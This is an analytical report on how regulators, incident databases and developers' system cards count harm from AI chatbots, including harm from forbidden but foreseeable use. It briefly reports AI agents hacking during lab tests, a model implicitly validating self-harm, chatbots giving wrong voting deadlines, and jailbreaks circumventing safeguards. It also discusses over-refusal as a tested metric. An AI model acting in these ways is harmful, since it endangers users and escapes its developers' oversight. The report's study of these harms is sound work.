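Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Because the classification depends on what a model can do, a provider cannot avoid Article 55 by prohibiting certain uses, although it can avoid Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems, by properly excluding high-risk uses.

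The Article 55 duty covers the harms in the Act's general definition of a serious incident, so one death is enough. The draft guidance excludes "wrong, unexpected use" from Article 73, but the European Commission expressly left the Article 55 duty out of that guidance.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code whose signatories can use it to show that they comply. It sets a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved:

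| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The signatory must report the harm if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused it, even if it has no proof. A provider that believes the user was mainly to blame may therefore still have to file a report. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

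Unlike the American forms, the Code requires signatories to report how their safeguards performed. Their root cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to those outputs, "including the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The Commission published a template with matching fields on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A provider that attributes an incident to a user's jailbreak must therefore also report that its safeguards were circumvented.

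Providers don't have to complete the field in the first report, so the information may arrive weeks later, in an update or in the final report, which is due within 60 days after the provider has resolved the incident. The field also refers to mitigations for systemic risk, such as safeguards against help with biological weapons, and a filter meant to stop suicide advice or a warning about medicine doses may not count as one. However, the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a provider's analysis would be incomplete if it left out an ordinary safeguard whose failure contributed to a death.

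The parent's case could be reportable under these rules even though it fell outside Article 73. If the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk, the child's two nights in hospital might count as serious harm to health. The provider would then have 15 days to report it, but would first have to learn of the overdose. The Code directs signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases, and to inform users of any channels for direct reports. If the hospital never asked where the dose came from, the case would not appear in any of these sources.

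It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that hack reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The Code gives cybersecurity breaches their own deadline, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them as a separate harm. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv, for its article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear on this threshold.

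The AI Office may soon have to take a position. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents, an investigation that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as the first test of these rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases concern models that misbehaved during the companies' own tests, so they may settle the severity threshold but clarify little about users who break the terms.

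### What the databases count

Under the OECD's definition of an AI incident, the harm may come from a system's "development, use or malfunction". The definition doesn't qualify "use", so it includes forbidden use. It also covers a series of events. The 5,000 separate overdoses that California's "single incident" leaves out could count as one incident or as thousands. The European Commission wants its incident monitoring to align with the OECD's wherever possible, though the Act's thresholds are higher.

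The AI Incident Database, a public collection edited by volunteers and staff, has an even lower threshold for inclusion. It accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A plausible news story is enough, without confirmation from a court or regulator. This rule also admits events in which the AI turns out to have played no part, which is acceptable for a database meant to give early warning.

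To tell how much of the harm is misuse, a reader needs incidents to be labeled for intent as well as included. Two well-known schemes provide such a label, but they measure different things. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote a taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, with a field for intentional harm that records whether somebody designed the system to do harm. If a fraudster uses an ordinary chatbot to write scam letters, the answer is "no", because the chatbot's designers did not intend harm, even though the fraudster did.

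The AI Risk Repository, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), labels each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it and by whether the outcome was intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal. Neither label matches misuse in the sense of breaking a developer's rules. The "intentional" label covers fraud, but also a company knowingly selling an intrusive surveillance system to a willing customer, which breaks nobody's terms of use.

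The MIT repository's best-known figures are also easy to misread. Its first version, in 2024, classed about 35% of its entries as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and most of the rest did not specify intent. The entries were descriptions of risks that the researchers had collected from 43 earlier frameworks and papers. The percentages therefore reflect what experts had written about, and are not evidence that a third of actual AI harm is deliberate.

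The 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues pooled actually happened, and their label for misuse comes closest to the contractual sense. But any share calculated from such data depends on what the press chooses to report. Suppose a year has 100 frauds with faked video and 100 injuries from wrong medical answers. Journalists report 40 of the frauds, because fraud with a celebrity's face makes a good story, but they hear about only two of the injuries. The database then shows that 95% of the harm was misuse, although the true share was half.

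For most products, the bias is probably toward misuse. Victims of deliberate misuse usually know that something was done to them, and the police may announce an arrest. People who follow a wrong answer may never realise it was wrong. Lawsuits partly offset this bias, since a complaint about ordinary use can make headlines, as the suit over the woman with epilepsy did.

Coding adds another source of error. Coders work from news stories, which seldom mention the terms of service or include the full conversation, so they have to guess the user's intent from a few sentences. Using two coders helps catch careless mistakes, but it helps less if both are language models with similar training, because both may misread a story in the same way.

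### One death in every record

Adam Raine died before any of these reporting duties applied. Suppose the events his parents allege happened again in 2027, with a model large enough to fall under all four laws and a user in Europe, so that the EU's law applies. The user has bypassed a safeguard, which breaks the developer's terms, and the developer denies that the chatbot caused the death.

| Record | Is the death included? | What happens to the breach of the terms? |
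|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Almost certainly not | Irrelevant, as the event does not qualify |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Yes, if the provider reasonably suspects a causal link | The provider may have to describe the circumvention |
| OECD definition | Yes, if the use directly or indirectly led to the death | Irrelevant to inclusion |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, on the strength of the allegation | An editor may mention it in the description |
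| CSET's intent label | Applies to the database entry | "No", since nobody designed the chatbot to harm |
| MIT's intent label | Depends on the coder | May turn the death into an intentional human act |

The three American laws do not define "loss of control", so a family's lawyer might argue that a chatbot that breaks its developer's rules about suicide is out of control and therefore covered. The argument is not very persuasive, because the phrase more naturally describes a model that nobody can stop than one that gives a forbidden answer and then does nothing until the next message.

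The last two rows show how much can depend on a label. One coder may decide that the AI caused the harm unintentionally, by failing to keep to its safeguards. Another may decide that a human caused it intentionally, because the user meant to die. Both codings follow the MIT scheme. If the second is used, anyone who estimates malicious use by counting "intentional" cases would count a suicidal teenager as a malicious user.

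The developer's denial matters only in the European row, where a developer need not report if it has no reasonable suspicion that its model contributed. But the developer has the transcripts, and a complaint that quotes them at length would make it hard to claim that it has no such suspicion.

### What should a report contain?

Researchers proposed standard reporting fields before most of these laws existed. In a January 2025 CSET paper on mandatory reporting, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase recommended that a report contain the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context and circumstances. The following month, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, most of them optional.

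Under CSET's proposal, developers would report a breach of the terms in the item for context and circumstances. That item fits any event, but two developers could fill it in so differently that nobody could compare their answers. American states chose an even simpler form with four items. It takes a few minutes to complete, which makes sense for a report due within 72 hours, but it leaves the regulator with little to analyse unless it follows up.

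The EU's template is the most useful of the newer approaches for counting misuse. It covers the root cause, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the provider's response, and any connected patterns, including data on near misses. Near misses are especially informative about safeguards. If 200 people a month get round the same filter and one of them is hurt, a report on the injury alone makes the failure look 200 times rarer than it is.

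To write that kind of report, the provider may have to search its logs for similar conversations, which means looking at what many uninvolved people wrote. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak could also help others repeat it. The Code allows the level of detail to vary with the severity of the incident and allows signatories to redact information that other EU laws protect. The public part of the record would still need to be much shorter than the regulator's copy.

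California has not yet published its first summary of incidents, which will be an early test of the simple form. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have effects elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of those choices is whether to request a root cause after receiving the short report. If the state did, officials could distinguish a stolen model from a tricked one without changing the statute's definition of an incident.

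## What do system cards and safety evaluations test, and what do they leave out?

A system card reports how a model behaved in tests before its release. Most of the safety tests check whether the model followed the developer's own policies, so they can find only the kinds of harm those policies cover. A wrong answer to a permitted question usually lowers the model's capability score, if it is counted at all.

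### How a policy becomes a pass mark

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tests the model with prompts that ask for harmful things, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. A grader compares each answer with the policy, and Anthropic publishes the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the answer did not help with the requested harm.

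The grader is often another language model. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model built for this kind of job. It classifies content against whatever policy its user supplies, so the same answer can be acceptable under one policy and unacceptable under another. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, an answer passes the main metric, "not_unsafe", if it contains nothing that the relevant OpenAI policy disallows.

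Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts that ask for forbidden things and 1,000 that ask about sensitive but permitted topics, including medicines. The model handles 950 of the forbidden requests safely, a rate of 95%, and refuses two of the permitted ones, an over-refusal rate of 0.2%. One of the permitted prompts is the parent's question about paracetamol syrup. The model answers with a dose several times too high, but it passes because it did not refuse. If it had declined to give a dose without knowing the syrup's strength, a strict grader could have failed it. Both published rates could improve from one model to the next while the number of wrong doses went up.

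Anthropic also defines over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that the model declined to engage with. This is useful to measure because a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines helps nobody, but the rate doesn't show whether the answers are right.

Testing for a harm can make it visible. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o discussed the risk that users would come to rely on the model emotionally, but OpenAI only added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health to its main set of safety tests in October 2025. Before then, that set had no test for whether a model encouraged unhealthy attachment.

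Policies can also make a defensible answer fail. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for an illegal drug but explained how to make injecting safer. Many people who work with drug users would call that good advice. Anthropic's graders flag such answers for their practical detail, and the company calls this grading deliberately conservative.

Developers often grade models against a broader policy than the list of uses they forbid to customers. Anthropic also tests for user wellbeing and bias, and OpenAI grades against safety policies that govern the model's behaviour. Anthropic's experts also read transcripts and noticed a tendency that percentage scores would not have revealed: the model implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, even in answers that discouraged it. So an evaluation may still find a harm that is missing from the usage policy, provided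 that another policy covers it or a reviewer is looking for it.

### What the developers measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after Anthropic's. Both companies released newer models in November, but the September cards show how they divide the work.

| What the test covers | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | Harmless response rate: 94.67% through the developer interface, 99.53% on claude.ai | Safe completion rate, on difficult cases drawn from real use |
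| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | Over-refusal rate: 0% through the developer interface, 0.34% on claude.ai | Helpfulness on legitimate requests, plotted against safety |
| Long or emotional conversations | Appropriate response rate for suicide and self-harm: 60% through the developer interface, 94% on claude.ai | Conversations in which the danger emerges gradually, and simulated users with mental health problems |

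Anthropic's two sets of figures come from the same model. On claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, a system prompt (instructions added to every conversation) tells the model how to handle sensitive subjects. Customers who use the developer interface, or API, write their own system prompt or go without one. Without the claude.ai prompt, the model failed on forbidden requests about eleven times as often.

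The difference matters most in conversations about suicide. On single messages that might indicate a risk, the model responded harmlessly more than 99% of the time in either setting. In the longer conversations, a second Claude model plays a user, following a script by Anthropic's experts, and the tested model has to behave appropriately throughout. The API result of 60% has a margin of error of 14 points. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, the test probably included only about 50 conversations, so the apparent improvement over Claude Mythos 5, which scored 54%, may be chance. The gap between 60% and 94% is too large to be explained by chance.

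Anthropic has relied on the system prompt for this before. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported that the models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. Changing the prompt is quick and apparently effective, but it protects only claude.ai users. Anthropic encourages API customers to apply similar safeguards.

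OpenAI built its benchmarks from cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A product that scores 80% on such a test might therefore be safer than one that scores 99% on an easy test. OpenAI found that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor across all the safety evaluations, which is good evidence of progress but does not show how often users get harmful answers.

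Google has reported some of its results only as changes from an earlier model. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, did 4.1% worse than its predecessor at keeping its written answers within Google's safety policies, and 9.6% worse when the prompt included an image. Both tests ran without human review. Google deserves credit for publishing the decline, but without a starting level, readers can't work out how many answers broke the policies. Google's model cards have also reported unjustified refusals as changes from an earlier model.

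### Which tests involve ordinary users?

Many of the safety tests involve a user who wants something forbidden. The harmless prompts come from people acting in good faith, but the score for them depends on whether the model answered. The tests on suicide and eating disorders probably come closest to representing the users who get hurt, because they involve people who may be in danger and are not malicious.

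OpenAI also tests the model with stricter limits for users under 18 than for adults. These tests cover six areas, including emotional reliance, eating disorders and self-harm, and Astra improved in all six. OpenAI again warns that the cases are difficult and that the scores do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

Tests of accuracy are usually in other chapters. Both cards report results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with marking criteria that 262 physicians helped write. The parent's question would fit well in that set. Anthropic puts HealthBench in its capabilities chapter, beside programming and mathematics, so an answer giving a dangerous dose would lower a capability score and leave the harmlessness figures unchanged. OpenAI gives health its own chapter. It also tests for hallucinations, meaning invented facts, in cases that users had flagged,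 which is a sensible way to include ordinary complaints in an evaluation.

Whether a company classifies a test as a safety or a capability evaluation makes no difference to the patient, but it can affect how the company responds to the result. A poor safety score may delay a release or lead to a new safeguard, while a mediocre capability score mostly matters for marketing. Anthropic also opens its chapter on suicide and self-harm by stating that Claude is "not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition". This is an intended-use definition within a safety evaluation, and Anthropic is right to run the tests despite it.

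Most evaluations also cover only one conversation, however long, while people who become attached to a chatbot may talk to it every day for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Its 2026 system card describes a partial remedy called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports better results on tests that include it.

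### Catastrophic misuse and everyday misuse

Developers treat a terrorist's misuse of a model as their own problem before release. But if an ordinary user is harmed by a use the developer forbids, the developer may later attribute the harm to the user. This asymmetry is real, though the system cards support only part of it.

The developers set thresholds in advance for catastrophic risks, which Anthropic addresses in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It therefore released Fable 5.1 to the public with biological safeguards and offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. It also chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity,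 which required safeguards even for internal use, and paused internal work that did not comply.

Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. Self-harm and bad medical advice are not among them. The report also includes an exploratory approach to misaligned models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the latest version of the framework to April 2026.

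Outside testers can also change a product before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received early access on October 26, 2026, and reported its first findings four days later. With the system's biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them, and released the model on November 17. The versions with full safeguards had refused from the start, so the public would probably have been protected anyway. OpenAI still strengthened the model's own refusals, although its usage policy already forbade weapons development.

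Everyday misuse gets similar but milder treatment. Both companies test for it before release, and Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch in response to its reviewers' findings. But Anthropic doesn't say what rate would have stopped the release when it reports its 60%, and OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for these tests without giving a number. Children are partly an exception, since Anthropic requires business customers that serve minors to adopt additional safeguards.

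Neither company blames users in the parts of its system card that cover these tests. That blame comes later, in other documents, as when OpenAI pleaded misuse in the Raine case. A company can therefore count a jailbreak as a failure of the model in its system card and later, in court, as a breach by the user. Engineers and lawyers have different jobs, so a legal defence does not prove that the engineers have stopped caring, but people who read the two documents get different answers about whose failure it was.

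Developers have good reasons to set stricter rules for catastrophic misuse. Nobody can compensate the victims of an epidemic, and a developer cannot wait for the first one to learn where its safeguards are weak. Strict rules also affect fewer legitimate users there, because few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and those who do can apply for access. Millions of people, however, have legitimate questions about medicines, diets and suicidal feelings. If a chatbot treated these questions as cautiously as requests about pathogens, many people would not get answers they need. Mistakes in ordinary use also show up sooner and in greater numbers, so a developer can correct them along the way.

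But small harms add up, as in the hypothetical case of 5,000 separate overdoses that the three state laws would not count. The developer also has the same control over the model in both cases. And the victim of everyday misuse is often the user, the person least able to bear the blame.

These arguments justify different thresholds and amounts of caution, but not different answers about what failed. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping, the developer treats this as evidence of a weakness in its safeguards. A desperate teenager who uses the same trick reveals the same kind of weakness.

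### OpenAI's figures on distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure.

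OpenAI is not known to have updated these estimates by early December 2026. At the same rate, 1.5 million out of a billion weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning.

The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Roughly one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product this popular will have many such users, and some of them may be better off for having talked to it. But because these thoughts are so common, the use is foreseeable. A company that can estimate that more than a million people a week use its product this way will struggle to call the use extraordinary, even if its terms forbid part of what they ask for.

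OpenAI published the figures six months after Adam Raine died, so they are not direct evidence of what it knew in April 2025, though it already held the conversations from which it could have made a similar estimate. The argument that OpenAI knew is much simpler for harm that occurred after October 2025. Lawyers may advise other companies never to make such estimates. That would be a bad result, and courts could discourage it by asking what a developer would have found if it had looked.

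The estimates can't be combined with test scores to count how many people received a bad answer each week. OpenAI reported in the same month that its updated model met its standards in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people gives 108,000, but the true number could be far lower because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. The public has no way to work out the true number.

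Finding it requires sampling real conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that safety tests for mental health mostly use small sets of simulated conversations, whose relation to real use is unknown. They repeated four published tests and also examined 20,000 real conversations. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which sells a mental health chatbot and so has an interest in the result. Sampling real conversations is still the right method, and the largest developers have far more data to sample.

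### A test of voting answers

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions that real voters ask. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

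Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

These voters broke no rule, and Anthropic's election test would not have caught the errors. For the September card, Anthropic tested the model on 300 election prompts that violated its policy and 300 harmless ones. On claude.ai, the model responded harmlessly to all the violating prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. A model could get the same perfect scores while giving every voter the wrong date, because the test of harmless prompts counts only refusals.

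Anthropic objected that part of the nonprofit's test used the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, and its own figures on suicide show how much the interface can matter. A test should use the product that the public uses, or at least show that the difference is harmless. Amazon had a similar point when it complained about the ACLU's choice of threshold for Rekognition. But for such an objection to succeed, several things have to be true:

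- The tested version differs from the one that people use.
- The difference could plausibly change the result in question.
- The failure becomes rarer when somebody repeats the test on the normal product.
- Few people depend on the version that the testers used.

Anthropic's reply meets the first condition for part of the test, but it is less certain that it meets the second. A system prompt that makes a model more careful about suicide will not give it Michigan's deadlines, although a product that searches the web or links to official sites might do better. The system prompt made no measurable difference in Anthropic's long election conversations, which involve users trying to misuse the model. The model behaved appropriately in 90% of these conversations through the API and 88% on claude.ai.

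The third condition settles most such disputes, and the nonprofit's answer counts against Anthropic on it. Anthropic could rebut that answer by publishing the error rate for the same questions on claude.ai. It would also have trouble with the fourth condition, since it sells the API to businesses that build products for the public. If a local news site offers voters an assistant built on Claude, its readers never see claude.ai. The site should test its own assistant, but readers who get a wrong answer from it are still using Claude.

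### Failures that bug bounties exclude

People outside a company often find failures that its tests missed. Software companies encourage this with bug bounties, which pay for reports of security holes. AI developers have adopted bug bounties too, but with narrow limits.

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers unless they had an additional, verifiable security impact. It would not pay for a report that the model had given harmful instructions or made things up. It said such problems are seldom separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a feedback form. Google took a similar approach in October 2025, when it launched a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. It pays for attacks that make an AI product leak data or take unauthorised actions, and directs complaints about content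 to the product's feedback button.

It makes sense for a security team not to pay rewards for false answers. A hole in a login page is either there or not, while a model may give a wrong drug dose once in 300 attempts. If a company paid for every false answer, people could keep collecting rewards indefinitely. But people who report a false answer through the feedback button get no case number and usually no reply, and nobody outside the company learns how many people have reported the same thing.

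The exceptions follow the same division as the safety frameworks. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered rewards for general ways round their safeguards against catastrophic misuse. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its biological safeguards. A nurse who reported that a chatbot kept confusing two strengths of paracetamol syrup would not have qualified for any of these rewards.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), starting with a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. They define "flaw" broadly to include safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security holes. They also want developers to run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Because a flaw in one model often exists in others,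 they propose a shared system for passing reports on to every company affected.

The form asks for the system version, what happened, how to reproduce it, and which policy or expectation it violates. That last item can refer to the usage policy, the system card, or an expectation that nobody has written down. The nurse could therefore report the wrong dose as a flaw even if no published policy mentioned doses. She could also estimate how common the problem is, which would give the developer a reason to search its logs.

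A broad programme would attract many poor reports that somebody would have to read. Longpre and colleagues expect reporters to supply enough detail for the company to sort reports by severity. Small developers might still struggle with the cost of reviewing them, so they would benefit most from a shared centre that merged duplicate reports. Cost is a weaker excuse for the largest developers, because they already use language models to grade hundreds of thousands of test answers and could use them to sort complaints.

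## How should harm from forbidden but foreseeable use be counted?

A developer should count harm from forbidden but foreseeable use as harm from its product, and record separately that the use broke its rules. Medicine regulators already do something similar. According to *Quantification of the prevalence of harms in healthcare related to drug treatment*, the World Health Organization defined an adverse drug reaction in the 1970s as a harmful, unintended effect at normal doses, which excluded overdoses. In 2010 the European Union widened its definition to cover medication errors, misuse and abuse. Article 101 of its *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) now requires member states to collect information on harm from use both within and outside a medicine's authorised terms.

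Regulators can count all these harms without treating them alike. Reports in the FDA's database of adverse drug events use separate terms for accidental overdose, intentional misuse, drug abuse and off-label use. *Exploring Human Misuse and Abuse of Veterinary Drugs* used such terms to find people who had taken animal medicines. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) compared five drug regulators and found that they sort reports of misuse by seriousness, as they do other reports. Medication errors are worth reporting partly because a confusing label or package may have contributed to them.

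If the invented overdose happened in Europe, these rules would let the child's doctor report it as an adverse reaction to paracetamol. The report would then enter the syrup's safety record, even though nothing was wrong with the syrup, while the chatbot that supplied the wrong dose might have no such record.

### Five answers instead of one label

People who classify a harm as "misuse" tend to settle several questions at once, even though those questions need different evidence. A better record would answer each one separately.

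| Question | Possible answers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use within the stated conditions? | Within, outside, unclear | The rules in force that day, with the clause quoted |
| Was it foreseeable? | Yes, no, unclear | What the developer knew, or could easily have learned, before the harm |
| Was there a safeguard, and did it hold? | None, held, failed, switched off | The transcript and the settings |
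| How much did the system contribute? | Little, some, most, unclear | What would probably have happened without it |
| Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply? | Developer, deployer, user, somebody else | The cost and likely effect of each precaution |

Allmendinger and colleagues already do some of this. Their coders must support every label with a word-for-word quotation, and when they find misuse, they also record whether the deployer, the user or a third party committed it. This distinction matters because a clinic that puts an unsuitable chatbot on its website has made a different mistake from a patient who believes what the chatbot says.

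The safeguard question needs four answers because a filter that failed and a filter that somebody switched off need different repairs. "Held" is one of the answers because harm can occur even when a safeguard works. For example, a chatbot can refuse a request and the person can find the same information elsewhere, in which case the system's contribution would be small.

Contribution is the hardest to judge, and the system's autonomy is not a reliable substitute for it. Allmendinger and colleagues have their coders choose among four levels of autonomy, from a tool that a person operates to an act that no person reviews. The person harmed never counts as the reviewer. The parent stood between the chatbot and the child, so a coder would probably record a human in the loop. If an adult took a wrong dose on the same advice, nobody would be in between, and the coder would record no human in the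 loop, even though the chatbot contributed the same wrong number.

Economists call whoever could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that in economic analyses this tends to be the developer. Operators can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous, or as developers know much more about them than operators do. Somebody still has to check whether this holds in each case. The parent could have read the bottle in ten seconds, but only if something had prompted a doubt. The developer could have made the chatbot ask for the syrup's strength, which would have protected other parents too. The record should include both precautions.

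The least-cost avoider is not necessarily the party to blame or the party who should pay. A fraudster is entirely to blame for a scam, even if a bank could have stopped it most cheaply. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards. This part of the record should include only the ability to prevent harm.

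None of the five answers should determine whether an event enters the record. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes, the definition of an incident affects what gets monitored, reported and investigated. If a developer left every harm from unforeseeable misuse out of the record, it would have no way to notice when that misuse became common.

### Tests for foreseeability

A use can be foreseeable even when it is banned. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that designers cannot control everything people do with a product, so engineers must account for "foreseeable (even if prohibited) uses".

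The developer's logs are the best evidence, because they record what people did. If 3,000 of last year's conversations resembled the one that led to the harm, the use was ordinary, but a single similar conversation proves little. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a prudent developer must act on what it learns from its systems. It compares developers with a tugboat operator who had failed to acquire the means of learning about a danger. A developer that already has the warning signs and ignores them is arguably in a weaker position than that operator.

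Earlier reports include complaints, lawsuits, research and incidents at other companies. A report about a rival's chatbot counts if the two products work similarly. Marketing is also good evidence that a use was foreseeable, since a firm that offers a product for a purpose has invited people to use it that way.

A product's capabilities are weaker evidence that a misuse was foreseeable. A general-purpose model can help with almost anything, so this test alone would make nearly every misuse foreseeable. But it does defeat the common excuse that nobody could have predicted the exact failure. According to *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), if models of a certain kind are known to behave erratically, then erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, whatever form it takes. So if a developer knows its chatbot sometimes invents numbers, an invented number is a foreseeable failure, even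 if nobody could have predicted which number it would be.

The last test is how much effort the misuse took. Tired or hurried people will misuse a system if it takes only one sentence or one click. Uploading a bad photograph is as easy as uploading a good one, and Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" pictures in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year, according to a report cited in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022).

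Evidence from any one of logs, earlier reports or marketing should be enough to call a misuse foreseeable. The product's ability to do the task and the low effort the misuse requires should count only together. Someone would still have to decide how common a use must be before a developer should expect it, and a regulator could reasonably set a lower threshold when the harm is death than when it is a few hours of lost time.

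### An invented ledger

In this example, with invented figures, people use a chatbot for 10 million sessions in a year, 8 million of them within the stated conditions. There are 200 harms: 50 from use within the conditions, 130 from foreseeable misuse and 20 from unforeseeable misuse. The developer could publish any of four rates.

| What the developer counts | Calculation | Harms per million sessions |
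|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | 50 ÷ 8 | 6.25 |
| Permitted harms, divided by all sessions | 50 ÷ 10 | 5 |
| Permitted use and foreseeable misuse | 180 ÷ 10 | 18 |
| Everything | 200 ÷ 10 | 20 |

The rate of 5 is simply a mistake, because its harms and its sessions cover different uses. The other three are all defensible. (The 18 does include the unforeseeable sessions in its exposure, but these should be too few to matter.)

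In the developer's favour, the rules do identify the more dangerous uses. The 2 million sessions outside the conditions led to 150 harms, or 75 per million, which is twelve times the rate for permitted use. But those sessions account for three quarters of the harm, so a public that sees only the permitted-use rate of 6.25 per million learns little about the product's effects.

Now the developer forbids a use that led to 30 of the 50 harms in permitted use, such as asking for a child's medicine dose. It changes one sentence in its terms and nothing in the product, and people keep asking. The permitted-use count falls from 50 to 20. If the newly forbidden use accounted for 1 million sessions, the rate for permitted use falls from 6.25 to about 2.9 per million. The developer could truthfully announce that harm in permitted use had dropped by 60%. But the 30 harms now count as foreseeable misuse,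 raising that total to 160, and the rates of 18 and 20 have not changed.

If the developer also made the chatbot ask for the syrup's strength, and this prevented half of the 30 harms, the total would fall to 185, or 18.5 per million sessions. A developer can therefore lower the total rate with a ban that protects people, but not with a change of wording alone.

Exposure is fairly easy to estimate. If reviewers sampled 10,000 sessions at random and found 2,000 outside the conditions, they could estimate the yearly total at 2 million, give or take about 80,000. Harms are much harder to count because many go unreported, as with the FDA's device reports. These rates are therefore better for tracking one product over time than for ranking products, and even then, adding a reporting button could make the product look more dangerous.

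### Which count suits which purpose

Engineers need a record of all 200 harms, grouped by what went wrong. A model that confuses two strengths of syrup has the same fault whether or not the terms of use allow the question. The 20 unforeseeable cases may be low priorities for repair, but some of them could share a cause with the other 180.

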